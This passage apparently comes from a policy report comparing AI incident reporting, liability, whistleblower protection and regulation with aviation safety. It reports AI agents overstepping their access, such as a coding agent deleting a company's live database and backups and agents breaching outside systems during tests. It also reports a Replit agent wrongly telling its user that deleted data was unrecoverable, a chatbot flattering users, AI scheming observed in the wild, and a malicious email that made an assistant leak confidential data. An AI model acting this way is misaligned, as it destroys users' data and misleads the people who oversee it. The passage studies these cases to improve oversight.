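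Someone acting alone can still get limited help quickly. In April 2026, a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her got a temporary court order within about a week of suing. The order required OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

American states may be stronger opponents for AI developers than individual victims are. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October. The eight mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. A state making this claim generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. The suits also cite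 the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If Iowa wins, a court could hold a developer responsible for harm from a model it had not released.

It is less clear what a company can do when somebody else's agent breaks into its systems. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that American hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as the one who gains access. Techdirt notes that it is still difficult to determine which person that is.

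### Do influential people share the danger?

Executives, officials and journalists use chatbots too, much as they fly on the same aircraft as everyone else. If this gives them a personal interest in safe AI, developers should face some of the pressure that airlines do.

This is partly true. An executive whose agent deletes important files will complain, and a journalist who catches a chatbot inventing a quotation may write about it. Developers also use their own models heavily, so they run into many of the same faults. We should therefore expect developers to work hard on everyday reliability. Influential people also have children, which may help explain why the clearest product changes so far protect teenagers.

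But a flaw in an aircraft endangers everyone on board, while a flaw in a chatbot can harm some users and not others. A senator who asks for a summary of a bill is in little danger from a flaw that feeds a lonely person's delusions, and may use the product every day without ever seeing it. And neither Suzanne Adams nor the children at Tumbler Ridge were hurt because of anything they had asked a chatbot.

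Most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the developer, but the developer's own executives could also die. Fear for their own lives might still not make them careful, since teams in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues cut safety even though a disaster is the worst outcome for them too. Airlines have also become safer by studying one crash after another, which nobody could do with a disaster that killed most people.

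### When the damage is larger than the company

Even if courts always ruled for the victims, they could not make a company pay more than its assets are worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It could matter more for AI than it did for a single ship collision, because the projected losses are much larger.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion trains a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

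| Average per year | Everyone affected | The developer's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $500 million | $25 million |
| Benefit of the safeguard | $500 million | $25 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $200 million | $200 million |
| Net result | $300 million gain | $175 million loss |

The safeguard is clearly worth buying, but the developer's owners would lose money on it. They can lose at most the $50 billion their company is worth, so they ignore the other $950 billion of damage. The safeguard would pay for itself for them only if the company were worth at least $400 billion. Insurance would improve the developer's incentives only if careless developers paid higher premiums.

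Some developers, including Anthropic, are probably already worth more than that, so their owners have a great deal to lose, and the damages from a lawsuit over a single death would be far below the limit. The argument applies most strongly to smaller developers and to the largest disasters. For example, a severe pandemic that began with an AI model's help could cost many trillions of dollars. This harm is projected, and conscience, reputation or fear of prison might still restrain the people in charge.

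For smaller harms, uncertainty in court has a similar effect. If victims could prove their case only one time in four, a developer would on average pay for a quarter of the damage it caused, however rich it was. Larger awards could make up the difference, but only if victims could prove often enough that the developer's model was responsible.

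## Can AI harms be seen and traced back to the developer?

A developer can learn from a harm only if someone notices it, recognises that AI helped to cause it, and identifies the model and version. The developer then has to find out and change something. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of harms would lead to a correction (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nobody knows the real rates, which surely differ from one kind of harm to another.

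| Step | After a plane crash | What can go wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Almost at once | The harm builds up slowly, or no single case looks wrong |
| Someone recognises the cause | Everyone can see that an aircraft was involved | A forged video or an unfair score may carry no sign that AI produced it |
| Someone identifies the model and version | The aircraft has a registration number and maintenance records | A product may not reveal which model it runs, and the model may have changed since |
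| The developer finds out | The manufacturer usually joins the investigation | The victim complains to the deployer, or to nobody |
| The developer changes something | A regulator can ground every aircraft of that type | The developer may decide that the fault lies with the customer |

An airliner also carries recorders built to survive a crash, so investigators can often reconstruct the last minutes of a flight even if everyone on board died.

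Many AI harms have no single moment to reconstruct. A teenager may come to depend on a chatbot over several months without any event that a newspaper could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warned that its sources probably undercount such slow harms. None of the incidents included a child's own account, because every report came from journalists, regulators, companies or people in lawsuits.

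Other harms appear only in statistics. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Among 1,000 qualified women, it rejects 20 more than it would at the men's rate, but none of those 20 can tell she is one of them. To find the disparity, somebody would have to compare the results for many applicants, and the employer may be the only one with the data.

### What do the incident databases count?

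The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects news stories and public submissions about harms and near misses. Its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December, some 630 more than around November 10. It was adding nearly 30 a day, compared with about two a day for the AI Incident Database.

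The two totals differ so much because they measure different things. The OECD's monitor uses software to find, classify and summarize news stories, and a "hazard" can be a general warning. Its entries for December 2 include Elon Musk saying that AI might wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister telling students about fake videos, so its total is not a count of accidents.

The AI Incident Database is more selective, and its count is rising. It added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), then 148 between May and July 2026, and about 210 more by mid-November. Booth (2026) reported that incidents had already risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

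Some of this growth reflects how the editors work. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) says that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed faked election videos there and then searched past local news coverage. The same batch also includes an older case, a wrongful arrest from 2021.

Press attention distorts the count in both directions. Reporters cover more incidents when AI is in the news, but as AI becomes routine they may ignore failures that would once have made headlines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting is by far the larger effect. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news, but this isn't reassuring, because the proportion would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

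The press also notices some companies and some harms more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet. This could reflect carelessness at OpenAI or the attention that comes with having the best-known chatbot. According to the study, databases built on news overrepresent large English-speaking firms. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch, 27 were scams or impersonations and only five concerned jobs, prices or profiling. Scams may be reported more often because someone who loses $14,000 to a fake celebrity knows about the loss, while a tenant may not know that an algorithm has raised the rent.

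Many of the titles also include "purportedly AI-generated", so the editors weren't sure that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was.

### More harm, or more use?

Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because the number of people using it is growing quickly. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use a method from epidemiology to estimate harm and exposure separately. They tried it on conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a harm whenever the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

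| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, but each conversation became much safer. Someone looking only at the database would have seen a sixfold increase and might have concluded that chatbots were getting worse.

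The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and OpenAI had measured its failure rate on "challenging" conversations, so their estimate of harmful responses is probably too high. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that use had grown while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both had grown. Otherwise, the data were inconclusive. The direction is plausible, but the calculation was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish its figures. Google had released nothing comparable for Gemini by May 2026.

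### What can developers see?

Developers can see far more than any database records, and they have a more detailed view of their products in use than any aircraft manufacturer has had. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December, so that share would be about 1.3 million people a week.

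A developer can also act quickly on what it finds. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's tests that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers to about 20% of these conversations in August and September 2025, and to about 8% after an update in October. An improvement of that size in two months would be extraordinary in aviation, though OpenAI graded its own answers and an independent test might have given different numbers.

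Developers see little of what happens outside the conversation. A developer can read the medical advice its model gave, but usually can't tell whether the user followed it. It may see a request for a fake nude image without knowing that the picture later reached everyone at the victim's school. People who never use the model, such as that student or a rejected job applicant, leave no complaint in the chat.

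Developers can see somewhat more of a model's effects when it works as an agent, because the result of each command comes back to the model. Even then, a developer may see that a deletion succeeded without knowing that anyone needed the files. Developers can't see what open-weight models do when others run them on their own computers. A developer that does see a danger may still respond badly, as OpenAI did when it closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account without telling the police.

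Changes in a developer's own misuse counts are also hard to interpret. A company that spends more on detection will find more misuse, so its counts may rise even as its product gets safer.

User complaints help developers trace some harms. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that a ChatGPT user who reports a problem can include a conversation ID that OpenAI can use to find the full record. A bystander has no such ID, and neither does someone whose bank or employer runs the model behind its own product.

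Outside researchers can find faults that neither users nor developers have noticed. In 2025, researchers discovered that a malicious email could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. This is the best case for the feedback chain, because it started with a near miss. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices left out details outsiders would need to judge whether the fix was adequate.

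Researchers have a harder time finding harm that has already happened. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for cases of AI systems scheming, which roughly means pursuing their own aims while hiding them from users. It captured only behaviour dramatic enough for somebody to post about, and many programmers can't share their employers' transcripts. The study concluded that the true rate is almost certainly higher, but nobody can say how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data.

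### How an agent deleted a company's data

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had given the agent a routine task in a test copy of the system.

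The agent had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a password-like token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete live data. The agent assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy, but in nine seconds it erased the live database and the backups stored with it.

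| Step | What happened in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|
| Harm | On April 24, the agent deleted the database. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of them |
| Noticing | Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive on X |
| Recognising AI as a cause | Crane had the agent's session in front of him and asked it for an explanation |
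| Identifying the model | Crane had chosen both Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6, so he knew |
| Telling the companies | Crane published his account on April 25, and the press took it up |
| Changing something | On April 27, Railway's chief executive said it had recovered the data. Railway also made deletions of this kind reversible for 48 hours |

The early steps worked about as well as they ever do because the damage was sudden and the victim was a technically skilled founder who knew which model he was running and could get a chief executive's attention. A car-rental clerk who found the bookings missing would not have known that Claude was involved.

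Railway made the resulting change, and it was a good one. Its website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the route the agent used did not. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says Railway has now closed this gap and also delays deleting backups. The change protects customers from their own mistakes as well as an agent's.

It's much less clear whether the feedback reached the developer. When Railway recovered the data, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Anthropic may have studied the case privately and trained later models differently, but outsiders couldn't tell. Railway's change doesn't protect people who keep their files elsewhere. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* later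 reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, had allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described a similar loss. So many people use these agents that a few stories can't show whether deletions are becoming rarer per task.

The companies and their critics also disagreed about the cause. Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its safety rules and Railway for giving every token unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but conceded that customers could easily miss them. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane. All of them may be partly right. An aviation investigator would probably list each failure as a contributing cause, but nobody had the job of doing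 so here.

Public records of the case are imperfect. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as the developer and names Anthropic's model in the title. A researcher using only that page to count incidents by developer could attribute this one to Cursor and miss Anthropic.

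### Why a confession is poor evidence

Crane's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every rule it had been given. This drew press attention, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. A model asked what went wrong will produce a plausible answer whether or not it describes what happened inside the model.

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's database and said that he couldn't restore it. He then restored it himself, Fortune reported. If he had trusted the agent's account, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit announced new safeguards soon after the incident.

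Activity logs provide better evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep all inputs and outputs of each part of an agent, including its instructions, the pages or files it read, its written reasoning and the commands it sent. Written reasoning can also mislead, since it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision, but investigators can compare it with what the agent did.

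They also need to know which version was running. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had caused the problem together. This resembles the unplanned interactions Perrow described. Nobody could have worked this out without a log of the changes. The model's name may not be enough to identify the version, because a chatbot's standing instructions can be changed without changing the model. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its instructions.

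Agent identifiers would help the companies that receive agents' requests. When Crane's agent asked Railway to delete the volume, Railway's system handled the request as if it had come from one of his ordinary programs. An identifier could have shown that an agent sent it, which model the agent ran on and whom it was working for. Railway could then have asked a person to confirm.

Identifiers become more important when agents give work to other agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the agent that started a task may not be at fault, because the error could lie in another agent, in a tool, or in the messages between them. It recommends that incident reports record how agents identified themselves at each handover. An identifier still wouldn't show why an agent made a mistake, and a criminal could forge one or leave it out.

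Provenance marks help trace images, sound and video. A company can attach signed data that identifies the tool behind a file, or hide a pattern in the file that a detector can find. A screenshot removes the attached data, while hidden patterns survive more editing, but someone who runs an open-weight model can often avoid adding them. Even a reliable mark identifies only the tool, so investigators would still need to find out who used it.

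### Who holds the evidence?

In the PocketOS case, the evidence was spread across four companies. PocketOS had the agent's explanation and the stray token. Railway had the deletion request and the surviving backups. Cursor knew how its product instructed and restrained the model, and Anthropic knew how it had trained the model. Crane could show what the agent did, but he couldn't find out whether Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in testing.

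Some of this evidence disappears quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. Short retention protects privacy, which matters when people confide in chatbots about their health. But a patient who discovers after six months that an AI tool gave harmful advice may find that the record is gone. As a sensible compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent handles money or other risky work.

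Outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to investigate AI harms. Anthropic investigated its own models' unauthorised actions during tests in 2026 and, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), blamed an evaluation in which Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected to the live internet. Tim Hua, writing on the forum LessWrong, disputed Anthropic's account of what the models had believed and urged the company to examine their internal states, which only Anthropic could do or allow others to do. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which is more than most companies offer after an accident.

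Even victims who are experts in AI can struggle to confirm which model was involved. In late October 2026, agents in a safety test by the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI. Trajectory told Epoch that the agents were publicly available frontier models. Epoch did not name the models or their developers in its report because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

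After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can take the flight recorders and demand the airline's documents. No independent body has a general mandate to do the same for AI. Legal duties to report incidents are still narrow, and Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. Courts can order a company to hand over its logs, but a victim has to know which company to sue and do so before the logs are deleted.

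## Can employees and companies report failures without being punished?

The people who build and test an AI model can sometimes find out how it failed when outsiders often can't. But they have reason to keep quiet if reporting the failure could get them fired or embarrass their employer. American aviation had the same problem in the 1970s and found a good solution.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

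On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United's new internal reporting program, and the airline warned all its pilots. But there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

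The FAA, the American aviation regulator, set up a national reporting program in May 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, and offered to waive some penalties. Pilots and others still distrusted it because the FAA was also the agency that punished them. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says the program ran for about a year "without result". The FAA then asked NASA, which does aviation research but can't penalise anyone, to run a new one. NASA's program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, opened on April 15, 1976.

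Anyone in aviation can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may call the reporter with questions. They then send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, remove anything else that identifies people or companies, and destroy the original. NASA puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

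If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but can't order them to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area of pavement for an open one.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The first is use immunity, which means that the FAA can't use the report to punish them. The second applies if the FAA learns about the violation some other way. It can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

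- the violation was accidental;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA had found no violation by that person in the previous five years; and
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days.

Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports on to the authorities with the names attached.

Reynard, who directed the system, thought in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that such a system might succeed without the waiver of penalties, but not without use immunity. But the FAA program had promised both protections and still failed. The biggest change in 1976 was that someone other than the regulator held the reporters' names. NASA also gave the industry a say through an advisory committee, whose members recommended the system to their unions. It acknowledged every report as well. With only one failure and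 one success to compare, we can't tell how much each of these changes mattered, but independence from the regulator looks like the most important.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. It has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or roughly one for every 250 reports. Reynard's staff found they couldn't tell which reports were trivial, because a report that looked unimportant alone could point to a real problem when combined with others. By the mid-1990s, people had admitted to human error in more than 70% of reports.

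These figures show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how many crashes it has prevented, and NASA accepts that nobody can know that. Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, since a report can save them from a suspension. That is probably a strength, because the system doesn't depend on unusually conscientious pilots.

### What plays this part in AI?

No organisation in frontier AI does NASA's job on a similar scale. The parts of the system have rough counterparts, but they are scattered.

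| Aviation | Nearest counterpart in frontier AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral agency receives the reports | Outside evaluators, such as METR | They usually need the developer's permission to investigate |
| Analysts remove the names | Anonymous channels, which California requires of the largest developers | The report stays inside the company |
| The regulator publishes the conditions for avoiding a penalty | Laws against retaliation | They cover only certain dangers and certain employees |
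| Anyone can read the anonymous reports | Failures that developers publish | The developer chooses which ones |

The FAA could reassure pilots because it was the agency they feared. An AI researcher is more likely to fear an employer, and a regulator can't promise that the employer won't fire them. It can only make retaliation illegal and help the employee afterwards. Removing names from reports would also protect AI researchers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of airline crews fly similar routes, but only a few teams train frontier models, so a detailed report of an unusual training failure might identify its author.

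### What the law protects

OpenAI once made departing employees sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their shares. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million in equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

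California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act partly closed this gap on January 1, 2026. Employees whose work involves the most serious safety incidents can now report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Developers may not adopt or enforce any contract that prevents these reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The law does not list journalists among the recipients, so a public warning like Kokotajlo's might still breach a confidentiality agreement.

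Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause this harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. An employee's fear that a chatbot would contribute to hundreds of separate suicides would not meet this definition. But any employee can report a breach of the Act itself. The largest developers, for example, break it if they make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or don't follow their own safety frameworks.

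The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds other gaps in the Act, whose bill number is SB 53. The Act doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although developers often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models. It also applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as a large developer.

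Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell the board about reports and responses every quarter. This channel is the most promising part of the law because a manager can't easily keep a report from the directors. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in about eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat because a court can award damages and the burden of proof can shift to the employer.

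There is no equivalent federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would let workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

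### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. METR had published a detailed report in late August. Nobody disputes these facts, or that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was the handling of sensitive information.

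OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation had found violations of clear policies and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR.

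The researchers gave their side in posts online and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still developing during the investigation.

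Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can still check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three deny leaking a story about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

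The two sides disagree about what the rules were and why OpenAI acted, and outsiders can't settle either question without the evidence from the company's investigation. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing that evidence. The researchers may also have broken a rule in good faith, especially if the rules were changing. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the company tolerates some public concern about safety. But OpenAI had endorsed the statement, so signing it is weak evidence that employees can disagree with management.

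Whoever is right about the dismissals, OpenAI's staff now know less than pilots do about what they can safely report. A pilot can look up the FAA's conditions before filing. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if every dismissal was justified. California's law may not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, because outside evaluators are not among the people it covers employees for reporting to.

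Balesni's work raises a similar problem with sharing safety information between companies. United's warning could not help TWA's pilots because it stayed inside United. AI developers can warn each other only if somebody talks to a rival, and an employer can reasonably worry that this will reveal trade secrets. Without clear rules, a careful employee may decide it is safer to say nothing.

### Do published failures amount to a reporting culture?

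Developers do publish some embarrassing failures, often in the system cards that describe a new model's tests and known faults, or in research papers. Several of the most important disclosures in 2026 concerned incidents and weaknesses that came to light outside an ordinary product launch:

- In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.
- In September, AI companies disclosed that agents had breached other outside systems during tests, including government websites, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
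- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly described the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

This public disclosure is much more candid than the shipowners were in Leo Tasca's four cases, where their part in the collisions came out only at trial. It is also better than what United did in 1974, because rival developers can read it and check their own models. Pachocki's admission is especially useful because it concerns a weakness that could make later failures harder to notice.

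But the company still decides what to publish. *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, warns that an organisation running its own reporting scheme may suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. The Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. A harder test is whether a developer will report a near miss that no outsider knew about. If a developer reports no near misses, we can't tell whether it had none or chose not to disclose them.

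Disclosing a failure can also expose a company to legal risk. The states now suing OpenAI cite the Hugging Face break-in, and other companies watching those suits may decide to disclose less. Immunity rules like aviation's would not have protected OpenAI either, because they exclude accidents. Aviation's rules do protect reports of near misses, but American AI developers have no comparable promise that regulators won't use such reports against them.

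Voluntary disclosure by AI companies is valuable, but it falls short of the reporting culture in aviation, where thousands of people report small mistakes, including their own, without asking an employer's permission. Managers have to approve a company's account of a model's misbehaviour, and that account can leave out management decisions that contributed to it, such as shortening the tests.

### Who can stop a launch?

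Aviation, unlike traditional shipping, trains junior crew to question the captain. NASA says its reporting system was key to developing that training from about 1979. Airlines later changed the second pilot's title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which made clear that watching for mistakes was part of the job.

Management can overrule safety advisers at OpenAI, just as a captain can overrule a ship's junior officers. This should be less dangerous than it is at sea, because a worried employee usually has days or weeks before a launch to go to the board, while the captain of the Torrey Canyon had minutes to correct his mistake.

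Employees will use that time to object only if they can do so without being punished. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Companies also find it hard to prove that they had another reason, so other employees may become more cautious about objecting even if OpenAI's account is true.

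Senior managers have shown they can stop work. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. But the company chose to do this, so the pause doesn't show whether someone lower down could have forced a halt against management's wishes.

An employee who can't stop a project can still resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The warning spread widely, and New York's city council arranged for him to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Amodei published his call for a slowdown soon afterward, though we don't know whether the resignation influenced him. Resigning can attract attention, but the employee gives up a job and can no longer see what the company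 is doing.

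## How strong is the regulation of frontier AI?

Employees who think an AI model is unsafe usually have to persuade their own managers. In aviation, a regulator can also overrule the company. The FAA sets safety standards and approves each new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. It can inspect factories, demand data, ground aircraft and punish companies that break the rules.

China comes closest to having all these powers over AI, but it uses them mainly to control the content that models generate for the public. The European Union gained most of them in August 2026, while American regulators have very few.

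| Power | European Union | California and New York | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Broad legal duties, with details in a voluntary code | Developers write their own and must follow them | No binding standards for frontier models | Yes, mostly for content and data |
| Approve before use | No | No, though New York requires registration | No | Yes, for public services that can influence opinion |
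| Inspect | Yes | No routine inspection | Only if the developer agrees | Yes |
| Demand data | Yes | Mainly the documents the laws list | No general power | Yes |
| Withdraw a model | Yes | No | No general power | Yes |
| Punish | Large fines | Small fines | Only under general laws | Fines and suspension |

### What is in force?

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and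 security, and Meta refused.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines, according to the article-by-article account in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could therefore owe $600 million.

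The Commission's AI Office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FAA's aircraft certification service has more than 1,300 staff and still leaves much of the checking to manufacturers.

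SB 53, the California law that protects some AI whistleblowers, has been in force since January. It requires each large developer to publish its own safety framework and lets the state fine developers that don't follow theirs, but it sets no safety standard that models must meet. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives developers a reason to make their commitments vague. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said that wording in its framework had been ambiguous (Nolan, 2026).

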